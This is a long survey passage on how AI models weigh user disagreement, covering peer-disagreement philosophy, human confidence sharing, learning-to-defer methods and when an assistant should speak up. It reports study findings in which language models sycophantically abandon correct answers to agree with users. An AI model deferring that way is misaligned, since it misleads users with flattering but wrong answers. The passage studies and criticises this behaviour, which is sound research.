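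Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that splitting the difference leaves out the evidence itself. Suppose you give a hypothesis a probability of 0.2, your peer gives it 0.8, and the evidence you share supports 0.2. Splitting the difference moves you both to 0.5, so you have to revise your view as much as your peer does, even though you read the evidence correctly and your peer misread it. Someone who knew only the two opinions might sensibly choose 0.5, but you still have the evidence. Kelly's alternative, the Total Evidence View, counts both the original evidence and the opinions people have formed about it.

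Kelly's objection to equal weight is sharper when both peers err in the same direction. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of only 0.3, but two peers have misread it and hold 0.7 and 0.9. Under equal weight, they should both move to 0.8, and that would count as reasonable, although neither had good grounds for a high credence before they met. An assistant and a user who share a misconception could reassure each other in the same way.

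Kelly treats equal weight as averaging, while Elga says the view doesn't generally require it. *What Is the “Equal Weight View”?* (2009) is about how hard the view is to state precisely in Bayesian terms. In the opening example, a user with a reliability of 0.7 who says B in effect gives A a probability of 0.3. Averaging that with the assistant's 0.85 gives 0.575, while Bayes' rule gives 0.71.

The two views agree whenever the assistant can run a decisive check. In the algebra problem from the start, x = 3 fails when substituted, which Kelly would count as evidence and Elga as a telling circumstance. The views differ when the user and the assistant have read the same ambiguous text, such as a lease that may or may not allow subletting. Kelly would favour whoever has read it better, but the assistant can't judge who that is without relying on its own reading. Elga's rule seems more usable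 there, because a developer can estimate from past cases how often the assistant is right in such disputes. Kelly's objection is still a good reason to reread the lease before counting opinions.

### Why sharing confidence can make a pair worse

One way to settle a disagreement is to follow whoever is more confident. *Optimally interacting minds* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2010) studied how well this works between people. Each pair saw two brief displays of six striped patches. In one display, a single patch had slightly higher contrast than the rest, and each person privately chose which display contained it. If they disagreed, they talked until they reached a joint answer.

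The researchers measured each person's sensitivity, s, by how sharply their choices followed the real difference in contrast. The model that best fitted the joint answers assumed that people share only their confidence:

s(pair) = (s₁ + s₂)/√2

Two equally sensitive people should together reach 1.41 times the sensitivity of either alone. If one has a sensitivity of 1 and the other 0.2, the pair should reach only 0.85, less than the better person alone. The pair matches its stronger member when the weaker one has √2 − 1, or about 41%, of the stronger one's sensitivity.

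The results followed this pattern. In the first experiment, 15 pairs with similar sensitivities outperformed their better members. In the second, the researchers secretly added visual noise to one person's display on some trials. The gain disappeared, and most pairs below the 40% mark did worse than their better member. In further experiments, pairs who couldn't discuss their choices gained nothing despite being told the right answers, while pairs who could talk gained without being told the answers.

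In a later paper, *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2012) attribute the losses to information that confidence leaves out. A person's confidence reflects the strength of what they saw divided by the noise in their perception. The listener hears only this ratio, so they can't tell a strong but noisy impression from a weak but precise one. If people could pass on both quantities, the pair's sensitivity would be √(s₁² + s₂²), which is never below that of the better member. The pair with sensitivities of 1 and 0.2 would reach 1.02.

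The 40% figure comes from people judging faint patterns, so it may not carry over to an assistant and its user, but the underlying problem probably does. To compare its own 0.85 confidence with a user's "I'm pretty sure", an assistant needs to know how often that user is right when pretty sure. *Does interaction matter?* found that adopting the more confident answer was as accurate as discussion when two people were about equally reliable, but less accurate when they weren't.

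### Estimating how reliable the user is

Stated confidence is easy to obtain, but *Interpersonal alignment of neural evidence accumulation to social exchange of confidence* cites many studies in which the same expression of confidence meant very different things from different people. Koriat (2015), in *When Two Heads Are Better Than One*, also found that confidence follows how many people give an answer, not whether it is correct. So on questions that most people get wrong, those who give the wrong answer are more confident than those who give the right one. A user's certainty therefore deserves the least weight when the assistant recognises a common misconception.

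A claim of expertise is useful in proportion to how often such claims are true and how much better experts do on the question. Suppose pharmacists are right on 90% of a certain kind of drug question and other users on 60%. If 80% of users who claim to be pharmacists are telling the truth, the group is right 84% of the time (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60%). That is slightly too low to outweigh the judgment of an assistant that is 85% sure. If only half the claims are true, the figure falls to 75%. Expertise also depends on the subject. Elga notes that someone can be your equal at arithmetic but not on euthanasia. A specific reason, such as the patient's kidney function, is better evidence than a job title because the assistant can check how it bears on the answer.

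A track record is the most direct measure, but it takes time to build. A developer might start each user at 70% and treat that estimate as worth ten past answers, seven right and three wrong. If the user gets four of the next five right, the estimate becomes 11/15, or 73%. After 36 right out of 40 in total, it would be 43/50, or 86%, which is just enough to outweigh the assistant's 85%. The results have to come from something outside the dispute, such as a test run or a published source, and most conversations end without one. If the results come from the dispute itself, the developer will repeat the mistake in Elga's horse race.

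If an assistant knows little about a user and estimates their reliability from their age, nationality or fluency in English, a cut-off for yielding turns small differences between groups into large differences in treatment, even when the group averages are accurate. Suppose an assistant is 65% sure of its answers to a set of yes/no questions. Users in one group are right 70% of the time and users in another 60%, independently of the assistant. By Bayes' rule, the assistant has a 44% chance of being right when it disagrees with someone in the first group and a 55% chance with someone in the second. If it always yielded to whoever was more likely to be right, it would yield to everyone in the first group and no one in the second, even though members of the second group are right in 45% of their disagreements with it.

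The assistant will often have better evidence than group membership, such as the user's working or observations. If it doesn't, checking the claim would help both groups, because at 44% and 55% neither side's answer deserves much trust.

### Whether models weigh sources sensibly

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, tried to separate reasonable movement towards an opinion from deference to the user. They asked six models for probabilities on three tasks: predicting how conversations would end, judging whether actions were moral, and judging whether behaviour was acceptable in a given country. Each question came in three versions, with no opinion, with the opinion of a person with a common first name, and with the same opinion expressed by the user. The measure is the change in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds:

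| Model | Shift when a named person holds the view | Further shift when the user holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.083 | 0.069 |
| GPT‑4o-mini | 0.323 | 0.075 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.183 | 0.201 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.264 | 0.351 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.079 | 0.624 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.042 | 1.163 |

With natural logarithms, a shift of 0.075 would take a probability from 50% to about 52%, and a shift of 1.163 would take it to 76%. GPT‑4o-mini therefore moved mostly because someone held the view, whoever it was. The two small Llama models barely reacted to a named person's view but deferred heavily to the user's. Since nothing suggested that the user knew more than the named person, the extra shift toward the user's view is hard to justify as a response to evidence.

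Atwell and colleagues also checked whether the models' probabilities followed Bayes' rule. They asked each model how likely an outcome was, how likely a piece of evidence would be with and without that outcome, and how likely the outcome was given the evidence. The first three figures determine what the fourth should be. When a model had already overreacted to the evidence, the user's opinion generally pushed it further from the consistent figure. When it had underreacted, the opinion usually brought it closer, which the paper describes as being right for the wrong reason.

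The consistent figure gives the user's opinion no weight, so an assistant that correctly learned something from a well-informed user would be marked as making an error. The test can show that an opinion moved a model's answer, but not how far the answer should have moved.

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) varied the apparent quality of the source in tests of four newer models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, and OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 Luna and Terra. They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing the wrong option that another model found most plausible. The sentence attributed the answer to the user, a friend or other acquaintance, an expert, a reference work, several independent sources or a lookup tool.

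The models responded to the quality of the source. They followed experts and reference works far more often than they followed the user, and they followed a source more often when the prompt gave its past accuracy as 90% rather than 50% or 20%. When a professor and the user endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually chose the professor's. But an unsupported claim influenced them more when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party, as in BASIL.

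Results from the lookup tool were especially influential. A user's report that the tool had returned an answer influenced most of the models nearly as much as the tool itself did. This is reasonable if users report results honestly and accurately, but it means a mistaken or invented report can be about as persuasive as an accurate one.

The researchers then tested whether the models were trying to please the user. They told the models in one condition that the user would see the answer and could respond, and in the other that only a private grader would see it. In both, they said that only factual accuracy would affect the score. The user's false belief had about the same effect in each condition, and separate checks confirmed that the models understood who would see the answer and could act on that information. Seeking approval in the moment therefore doesn't seem to explain much of the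 deference. Training on human approval could still have produced it, since a habit learned that way might persist when no user is watching.

Shapira and colleagues next compared how often each model adopted an answer from the user and the same answer from a source described as trustworthy. This time half of the questions were ones the model had first got wrong, and on those the suggested answer was correct.

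| Model | Followed the user | Followed a credible source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it also ignored most of the credible sources, including when they were correct. Neither model's overall rate of adopting claims shows good judgement, because on this mix of questions a model would get half its answers right by adopting either every claim or none. A model with good judgement would adopt claims that deserve belief much more often than claims that don't, but the gap between credible source and user was only 6 points for Opus 5 and 20 for Sonnet 5.

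Standing prompts against sycophancy made models less willing to follow credible sources as well as users, even though the prompts mentioned only the user. The two drops were closely correlated (0.87 across the frontier models). Deleting a few weights that supported sycophancy in two small open models had a similar side effect. A developer who measures only how often an assistant resists its users could therefore mistake general stubbornness for an improvement.

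Shapira and colleagues use Bayes' rule as an ideal for judging such changes, without assuming that models follow it. They leave open how much weight a user's confidence or claimed expertise should get, because that depends on the assistant's role and the stakes.

### When the expert is wrong

Sonnet 5's 98% would be sensible if credible sources were almost never wrong in a dispute, which is a stronger condition than being right on most questions. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT‑6 Astra, with web search and code execution, got 49 right.

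Astra's score was lower at first because several of its answers didn't match the experts' solutions. When the organisers went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in those solutions. After the experts corrected them, Astra's answer was right in each of these cases. An assistant that had deferred to the experts would have replaced correct answers with wrong ones.

Another physics audit found the same problem on a larger scale. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) examined 98 rejected questions from an expert-written set of 230, and attributed 86 to errors in the benchmark, 4 to the grader and 8 to the model. In a second set of 50 questions, 30 contained errors. Mistakes in an answer key come to light through disputed questions, so the key is wrong much more often on those than on the whole set, and the 86 out of 98 doesn't mean that physicists are usually wrong.

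The model's confidence doesn't settle a dispute. Without web search, Astra failed four of the 50 problems in TheoPhysEval, including two that it wrongly rejected as impossible to solve. Suppose a physicist and a model are each right on 95% of such problems and make their mistakes independently. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right, judging only by their records, so someone has to redo the calculation.

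## Deciding whether the model or the person should have the last word

The physicist and the model can compare answers only because both have done the calculation. Often a system has to choose who decides before the person has looked at the case, because asking them takes time or money. A hospital might let software read some scans and send the rest to a radiologist, and a website might let software remove obvious abuse but send doubtful posts to moderators. Learning to defer means training a system to make this choice, so that it hands a case to a person when the person is more likely to be right.

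### The loss and the ideal rule

The system has two parts. A predictor produces an answer to each case, and a deferral rule decides whether that answer stands or the person decides instead. Training needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the system did, and this one charges for the errors of whoever made the decision:

loss = (1 − s) × [model wrong] + s × ([person wrong] + c)

Here s is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it doesn't, and each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The penalty for asking the person, c, is measured in errors, so c = 0.05 means that asking 20 times adds the same penalty as one mistake.

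Nobody knows in advance who will be wrong, so the rule has to use probabilities. If the model is right with probability p on a case and the person with probability r, the expected loss is 1 − p when the model decides and 1 − r + c when the person does. Deferring is better when

1 − r + c < 1 − p, or equivalently p < r − c

A confidence threshold such as Chow's also defers to the person when p is low, but it uses the same cut-off for every case. The ideal cut-off, r − c, is higher for cases the person handles better.

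Suppose that 80% of cases are routine and 20% are rare, and that asking is free:

| Who decides | Routine cases | Rare cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 95% right | 60% right | 88% right |
| Person | 85% right | 80% right | 84% right |
| Model on routine cases, person on rare ones | 95% right | 80% right | 92% right |

The person makes more errors than the model overall, but using both works better than using either alone. Deferring to the person on a rare case cuts the chance of error from 0.4 to 0.2, so it is worthwhile as long as asking is less of a burden than 0.2 errors.

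Now suppose the person is right on only 50% of the rare cases. A system with a confidence threshold of 0.7 would still hand those cases to the person, because the model's confidence hasn't changed, and its score would fall to 86%. The ideal rule would leave them to the model and score 88%, the same as never asking.

Accuracy could still rise above 92%. If the model and the person make their mistakes independently, at least one of them is right in about 98% of cases. A rule that could distinguish individual cases within the two groups might gain some of the remaining six points.

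### From abstaining to deferring

In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) introduced learning to defer as an extension of abstention. They proved that ordinary abstention is the special case in which the person's expected loss is constant. In their medical example, a model that is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment would normally abstain on them, but if the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty.

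The researchers tested the idea on records of criminal defendants, predicting who would reoffend. A second neural network stood in for the human decision-maker and received information the model lacked about whether the defendant had gone on to reoffend violently. To make this simulated person unreliable, the researchers reversed its predictions 30% of the time for defendants below the average age, which left it less accurate overall than the model. The trained system learned to hand over older defendants' cases more often than younger ones'. The best combinations outperformed both the model and the simulated person. A rule that used only the model's score could not have adapted like this, because it had no access to the defendant's age.

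The loss above is hard to train on directly because it counts whole errors. A tiny change to a network's weights usually leaves every answer the same, so the loss doesn't show the training procedure which way to adjust them. Researchers therefore use a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute that responds to small changes. But minimising the substitute may produce a different rule from the ideal one. When Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, adapted the earlier loss to sorting images into ten classes, the system learned never to defer. The model's loss on the training images shrank towards zero while the simulated expert's stayed constant, so deferring never looked worthwhile.

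Their solution treats "defer" as one more possible answer. The network spreads its probability over all the ordinary answers plus this extra option, and the loss on each training example is

loss = −log P(correct answer) − [person right] × log P(defer)

If the person got the example wrong, training raises only the probability of the correct answer. If the person got it right, training also raises the probability of deferring, which limits how high the probability of the correct answer can go. Mozannar and Sontag proved that when the training loss is at its minimum, the network gives its best answer a probability of p/(1 + r) and deferring a probability of r/(1 + r), where p is the chance that the best answer is correct and r is the chance that the person is right. On the rare cases in the first example, these are 0.6/1.8 = 0.33 and 0.8/1.8 = 0.44, so the system defers. On the routine cases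 they are 0.51 and 0.46, so the model answers. The formula leaves out the burden of asking the person, but a developer can add it.

A simpler approach is to train one network to do the task and another to predict whether the person will be right, then compare their confidence. This also leads to the ideal rule if the data is unlimited and the networks are flexible enough. But with 2,000 training images, it reached 62% accuracy in one of the 2020 experiments, against 70% for the joint method. The simpler approach has to train two networks, and the first can't specialise in the cases where the person needs help.

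Combining two decision-makers can also create more unfairness than either shows alone, which auditing them separately would miss. Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier and 0.03 for a simulated moderator, but 0.449 when the simpler approach chose between them.

### Training in one stage or two

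In one-stage training, the system learns the predictor and the deferral rule together, which lets the predictor specialise. In two-stage training, the predictor already exists and the system learns only where to send each case. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (Cortes, Mao and colleagues, 2026) notes that two-stage training suits large language models, which are expensive to retrain and whose training data may be private. The same methods can route cases among several people or models.

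Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) developed surrogate losses for several experts that come with three mathematical guarantees:

- Bayes-consistency means that minimising the surrogate over every conceivable rule gives the ideal rule.
- Realizable consistency concerns the rules that a particular kind of network can represent. If one of them would make no errors, minimising the surrogate finds a rule that makes none.
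- A consistency bound says roughly how far the system can be from the best available rule when training stops short of the minimum.

Earlier loss functions for several experts had the first and third guarantees but not the second. The new guarantees still depend on assumptions. For two-stage training with more than two experts, the proof of realizable consistency assumes at most one expert is right on each case, which seems unlikely if the experts are competent.

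The gains in accuracy were small. On photographs of house numbers, the new one-stage loss gave 96.1%, compared with 95.8% and 95.9% for two older ones. But it left only 27% of the images to the model, while the older losses left 79% and 65%. The experiments penalized only errors, not consulting an expert. A developer who pays experts should include that cost in the loss, because otherwise a tiny gain in accuracy could require spending much more on experts.

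Two-stage systems can also rely too heavily on whichever expert is best on most cases. They overlook specialists and do little better than sending every case to that expert. Cortes and colleagues designed a training method to counter this. When they used it to route exam questions among language models, the method sent more questions to small, cheap models that could answer them.

### An early medical test

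Google DeepMind (2023) developed CoDoC with Google Research to decide whether to rely on a diagnostic model or on clinicians when interpreting a medical image. CoDoC bases this decision on the confidence score that the existing model produces. To train it, a hospital needs only past cases with the model's score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis.

In UK breast screening, two readers normally examine each scan, and their disagreements go to arbitration. Compared with that procedure, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives without missing more cancers, and it reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. In tuberculosis screening, it cut false positives by 5–15% for three of the five commercial models tested.

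Google DeepMind described these settings as hypothetical. The test used opinions that clinicians had already recorded, so it couldn't show how they would read scans if they knew the software had handled the others. It also assumed that there would be plenty of past opinions, and that clinicians would be available and perform as they had before. Later research has relaxed each of these assumptions, though much of it still uses simulated experts.

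### Learning about a person from few answers

Applying the ideal rule requires knowing how often this particular person is right on this kind of case, and a new colleague may have answered only a handful. Someone who gets 16 out of 20 answers right could plausibly have a long-run accuracy anywhere between 58% and 92%, and the uncertainty is greater for each kind of case because there are fewer answers to judge from.

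*Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) describes a way to train a deferral system on many people at once, using only a few answers from each. A network turns a person's past answers into a compact profile and predicts which other cases that person would get right. These predictions become extra training data for the deferral system, which can then adjust to a new person by building a profile from a few of their answers, without retraining. In runs with 20 or more labelled examples per expert, the system's accuracy quickly approached that of one trained on every expert's real answers.

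But the ten experts in this study were artificial. On the ten-class image tasks, each was always right on eight classes and always wrong on the other two, so a couple of examples per class revealed almost everything about them. Real people's strengths are much less clear-cut, and learning them would probably take more examples.

Choosing carefully which experts to ask can also reduce the number of labels needed. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) starts with many candidate deferral rules and discards those that perform clearly worse as results come in. For each training example, the method picks one expert at random and is more likely to consult them when the remaining rules disagree about that expert. It matched the accuracy of standard training with fewer than 40% of the usual expert queries.

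### When the expert has a queue

An expert's time is limited, so handing over one question delays others. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) includes this delay in the penalty for asking. In their experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for an expert review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. The experts finish a review in 35% of rounds.

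If no questions are waiting, a new one waits 1.9 rounds on average. The total penalty for deferring is then 0.25 + 1.9 × 0.03 = 0.31, so the system should defer when the model's chance of being right is below 0.69. If five questions are already waiting, the average wait is 16 rounds and the total penalty is 0.73, so the threshold drops to 0.27. A model that is right 50% of the time should therefore defer when the queue is empty and answer when five questions are waiting. These figures leave out the delay to questions that arrive later. Including it would lower both thresholds.

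The calculation also assumes the experts are always right. If they were right only 90% of the time, the threshold with an empty queue would fall from 0.69 to 0.59, because the experts could still answer a handed-over question incorrectly.

A system that learns on the job can check whether the model was right only when it defers to a person. If it relies on the model too early, it stops getting the reviews that would correct this mistake. Saketos and colleagues therefore use a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy, which rises towards the true figure as reviews accumulate.

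An experiment tested this with small Qwen language models, measuring confidence by how many of 20 sampled answers agreed. A system that took this figure at face value did fairly well on two sets of mathematics problems but badly on medical exam questions, where it led to between 20 and 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best learning method. Even when all 20 answers to a medical question agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%.

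### When the expert gets tired

People's accuracy also changes during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. They correctly cleared 83% of healthy cases in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. A rule trained on their average accuracy would defer to them too little in the early morning and too much in the late morning.

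Mou and colleagues therefore let the person's reliability, r, vary over time. One version of their system learns a separate deferral setting for each step of a work session. Another uses a recurrent network, which carries information from one case to the next, and factors in whether the person's last checked answer was right. The system can check only the cases it hands over to the person.

The researchers simulated experts whose accuracy changed over a session in the same way as that of three real image annotators. For the annotator whose accuracy fell most sharply, ordinary learning to defer got 90.4% of images right, and the two new versions got 93.8% and 93.7%. For the other two annotators, the gains were about 2 percentage points and 1 percentage point. The recurrent version's gains were similar when the researchers replayed the annotators' real answers, but there were only 200 answers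 from each annotator, so the smallest gain could have been due to chance.

Most of the improvement came from learning the usual pattern of decline. Withholding all feedback about the person's recent answers lowered the recurrent version's performance by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when the simulated expert had an unexpected lapse. A system that rarely defers may also fail to detect when a tired person has recovered, so it may need to hand over an occasional case to check. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, also from 2026, studies a related problem in which the available experts and their reliability can change from one round to the next.

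On chest X-rays, allowing for drift raised the average AUROC (the ranking measure described earlier) from 0.792 to 0.837 for one simulated radiologist. The researchers had exaggerated the decline over the working day to make the methods easier to compare, so the benefit in a real clinic could well be smaller. They have not tested the system with working clinicians. They also warn that employers could use its records of people's errors to monitor staff.

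### What carries over to a chat assistant

Learning to defer assumes that the system can assign each decision to the model or the person. A chat assistant can't, because the user always decides what to believe and do, and the assistant controls only what it says. Mozannar and Sontag call this the reverse of their setting, since the person chooses whether to accept the model's answer.

The ideal rule's central comparison still applies, because an assistant already makes it when it weighs the user's reliability against its own confidence. But estimates of both could be misleading if they come from a log of objections, since users who object are unlikely to be a random sample of those who received wrong answers.

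The full method does apply when the system itself can choose which model answers. The ChatGPT voice mode that miscounted the letters in "seventeen" could have passed the question to a stronger model. A deferral rule could treat the user's objection as evidence that the first model was less likely to be right, then compare its chance of being right with the stronger model's, taking into account the cost of the handoff.

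Some of the gain from good routing may disappear when the person deciding is the user. In the first example, suppose the assistant answers the routine cases and leaves the rare ones to the user. If the user adopts its answer on only a random half of the routine cases, accuracy falls from 95% to 90% on routine cases and from 92% to 88% overall. On the rare cases, staying silent may not leave the decision to the user either, because a user who expects the assistant to point out mistakes can take its silence for agreement.

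## Choosing when to speak up

If an assistant stays silent about a mistake, the user can become more confident in it. Speaking up also has drawbacks, since the assistant may be wrong and even a correct remark takes up the user's attention.

### The expected-value test

A contradiction changes the outcome only if the user follows it, and then it helps if it is right and does harm if it is wrong. The assistant should therefore speak when

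p × a × G − (1 − p) × b × L > c

Here *p* is the probability that the contradiction is correct, after the assistant has taken the user's view into account. Users follow a fraction *a* of correct contradictions and a fraction *b* of wrong ones. *G* is the gain from following a correct one, *L* is the loss from following a wrong one, and *c* is the loss from the interruption itself.

Suppose G and L are both 10, c is 1, and users follow 60% of right contradictions and 40% of wrong ones. If the assistant has a 70% chance of being right, the expected gain is 0.7 × 0.6 × 10 = 4.2 and the expected loss is 0.3 × 0.4 × 10 = 1.2. The net value is 3, which is more than the interruption costs, so the assistant should speak. At 40%, the gain and the loss are both 2.4 and the net value is 0, so it should stay silent. The dividing line is

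p = (c + bL)/(aG + bL)

which comes to 0.5 with these figures.

The threshold depends heavily on how well users can tell correct contradictions from incorrect ones. If they followed half of each, it would rise from 0.5 to 0.6. If they followed 90% of the correct ones and only 10% of the incorrect ones, it would fall to 0.2, so an assistant can raise contradictions that are probably wrong with a user who checks them well. The threshold also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If the harm of talking a user out of a correct answer were 30 instead of 10, the threshold would rise from 0.5 to 0.72.

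This kind of calculation predates language models. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a 2026 paper on proactive AI, credits an early version to Eric Horvitz, who weighed a program's possible actions against the downside of interrupting, the value of asking the user and the option of waiting.

OpenAI uses a similar calculation for software that reviews changes to code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that a comment is worth making if the expected benefit of a correct one exceeds the effort of checking it plus the expected harm from a false alarm. They chose to miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. Even a correct comment, such as one about a typo in someone's private research notebook, can have negative value.

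Programmers changed their code after 53% of the reviewer's comments on human-written changes, and after 46% of its comments on changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent. These figures roughly measure how often people follow the reviewer, but programmers can also act on mistaken comments. Trębacz and colleagues warn that silence carries a risk too, because teams could start treating a review with no comments as a guarantee.

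### False alarms when errors are rare

A detector that seems accurate can still be wrong in most of its alerts if users rarely make mistakes. Suppose a user makes 1,000 decisions, 5% of them wrong, and the assistant catches 90% of the errors. The table compares two false-alarm rates, meaning the share of right decisions that the assistant disputes. The last row uses the values from the first example.

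| | 10% false-alarm rate | 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions disputed (of 50) | 45 | 45 |
| Right decisions disputed (of 950) | 95 | 9.5 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 32% | 83% |
| Total value to the user | −250 | +178 |

A user who gets 10% of decisions wrong would be better off without the assistant. The same detector would work well for a user who gets 30% wrong, because 79% of its alerts would be correct. A developer who tests an assistant on questions full of planted errors can therefore greatly overestimate how well it will work for users.

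Catching fewer errors can be worthwhile if it also means fewer false alarms. If a stricter threshold cut the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% and the share of errors caught from 90% to 60%, the total value would rise from −250 to about +103.

Another approach is to decide in advance how many false alarms users will tolerate. *PROVIA* (2026), which is about spotting mistakes in videos of people doing practical tasks, compares detectors by the share of mistakes they catch at 0.1, 0.5 and 1 false alarm per minute of correct work. Even the strictest limit allows six an hour, which would probably be too many for a chat assistant. A system can also interrupt only for serious errors, as one in Kenyan clinics does with traffic-light colours.

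### Advising only some of the time

Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, gave an early demonstration that software can learn when its advice is worth giving. They recruited 1,096 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each person read short descriptions of 50 criminal defendants and estimated how likely each was to miss their trial or be arrested before it. An algorithm trained on past cases made its own estimates. Participants gave theirs first, and the five conditions differed in when they then saw the algorithm's:

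| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Influence of the advice | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Never | – | 0.719 |
| Always | 0.321 | 0.770 |
| At random | 0.769 | 0.755 |
| When a learned policy expected it to help | 0.810 | 0.781 |
| Exactly when it was closer to the truth | 0.787 | 0.825 |

Influence is 0 if people ignore the advice and 1 if they adopt it exactly. The score is 1 minus the squared error, so higher is better. The learned policy, trained on 6,250 earlier human estimates, gave advice in 37% of cases. The last condition used the real outcomes, which no working system would have, so it shows how much a better policy could gain.

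The policy gave advice when people's own estimates looked poor, which may explain some of the rise in influence from 0.32 to 0.81, but not much, because randomly timed advice had an influence of 0.77. The scarcity of the advice may explain more, since people in the random group who happened to receive less advice tended to follow it more closely (a correlation of −0.29). The wording may also have contributed, because the policy's messages warned people that their estimate was likely to be far off.

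Random advice influenced people much more than constant advice did, but their decisions scored lower. The learned policy improved on constant advice by only 0.011. About 65% of its interventions came when the algorithm was closer to the truth than the person was. With the policy's advice, people wrongly rated fewer law-abiding defendants as high-risk (23%, against 38% with constant advice), but they missed more of those who went on to break their release terms (51%, against 42%).

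People who always saw the algorithm's estimates also seem to have learned to copy it. The algorithm never gave a defendant a risk of zero, and these people predicted zero only 2% of the time, compared with about 11% for those who saw no estimates. Avoiding zero probably made them less accurate, because people without advice were more accurate than usual when they predicted it.

The effect of scarce advice may depend on how expert users think they are. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 455 people made eight personal-finance decisions with help from an AI. One group received advice every time. The other was told that the AI would advise only when it judged its input useful, and received none on two of the middle tasks, which the researchers had picked at random. On the last two tasks, both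 groups received advice under the same rules.

Among the 115 people who rated their financial skills highest, those with the selective AI switched to its recommendation 53.3% of the time, compared with 38.2% for those with the constant AI. Everyone else accepted the recommendation 68.1% of the time with the selective AI and 73.4% with the constant one, a difference that could be due to chance.

Silence may be only part of the reason for the experts' response. On the two tasks where the selective AI kept quiet, the constant AI recommended a different good option, even to people who had already picked a good one. Confident users may have tired of being contradicted for no benefit. If so, an assistant that quibbles with sound answers makes users less likely to listen when it corrects an important mistake.

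### Predicting whether the user will listen

A developer can also estimate how likely a particular person is to accept advice on a particular case. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2022), in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*, do this with a method called TeamRules. It first models when the person accepts advice that contradicts them, which depends largely on how confident they are in their own decision. It then learns a set of if-then rules that determine both when to advise and what to recommend. For each training case, the loss is

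loss = (chance of acceptance) × [decision wrong] + α × [advice contradicts the person]

The decision is the system's recommendation if it makes one, and the person's own choice otherwise. Each square bracket is 1 or 0, as in the loss for learning to defer. α is the burden of a contradiction, measured in errors. At α = 1, the system should never contradict anyone.

For a yes/no decision, exactly one side of a disagreement is right. If the system is right with probability q, its recommendation lowers the chance of error from q to 1 − q, so the loss favours contradicting the person when

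(chance of acceptance) × (2q − 1) > α

If q is 0.8 and α is 0.35, a 70% chance of acceptance makes the left side 0.42, so the system should speak. A 50% chance makes it 0.30, so the system should stay silent. TeamRules also withholds any advice that the person is more likely to reject than accept.

The researchers tested the method on simulated people. These are the shares of wrong decisions on a set of loan applications, with α at 0:

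| Where the simulated person accepts advice | Alone | Constant advice | TeamRules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only where their own judgement is weak | 22.9% | 10.0% | 11.1% |
| Mostly where it is weak | 22.9% | 24.1% | 21.1% |
| Only where it is strong | 22.0% | 41.2% | 22.0% |

Constant advice worked best for the ideal listener but nearly doubled the errors of the worst one, whom TeamRules learned not to advise. The gain was under two percentage points for the person in between, who is probably the most realistic. These figures also depend on the system knowing exactly when each person will accept advice. A real system would have to learn that from a limited number of past responses.

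People tend to reject advice when they feel sure of themselves, so a system that speaks up only when it predicts agreement will stop correcting users who are confidently wrong. TeamRules applies its 50% cut-off however serious the mistake is, but the expected-value test has no such cut-off. Suppose users follow only 10% of right warnings and 5% of wrong ones, and the assistant is 95% sure. If G and L are both 10, the net value is 0.93 and the assistant should stay silent. If they are both 100, the net value is 9.3 and it should speak up, even though the user will probably ignore the warning.

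### Second opinions in breast screening

Radiologists in Germany's breast screening programme have used software that can contradict them as they read scans. As in the UK, two radiologists normally read each scan, and if either finds it suspicious, a conference decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the PRAIM study, in which radiologists at 12 sites could choose to read scans with software from the company Vara. Some of Vara's staff worked on the study. If a radiologist called a scan normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

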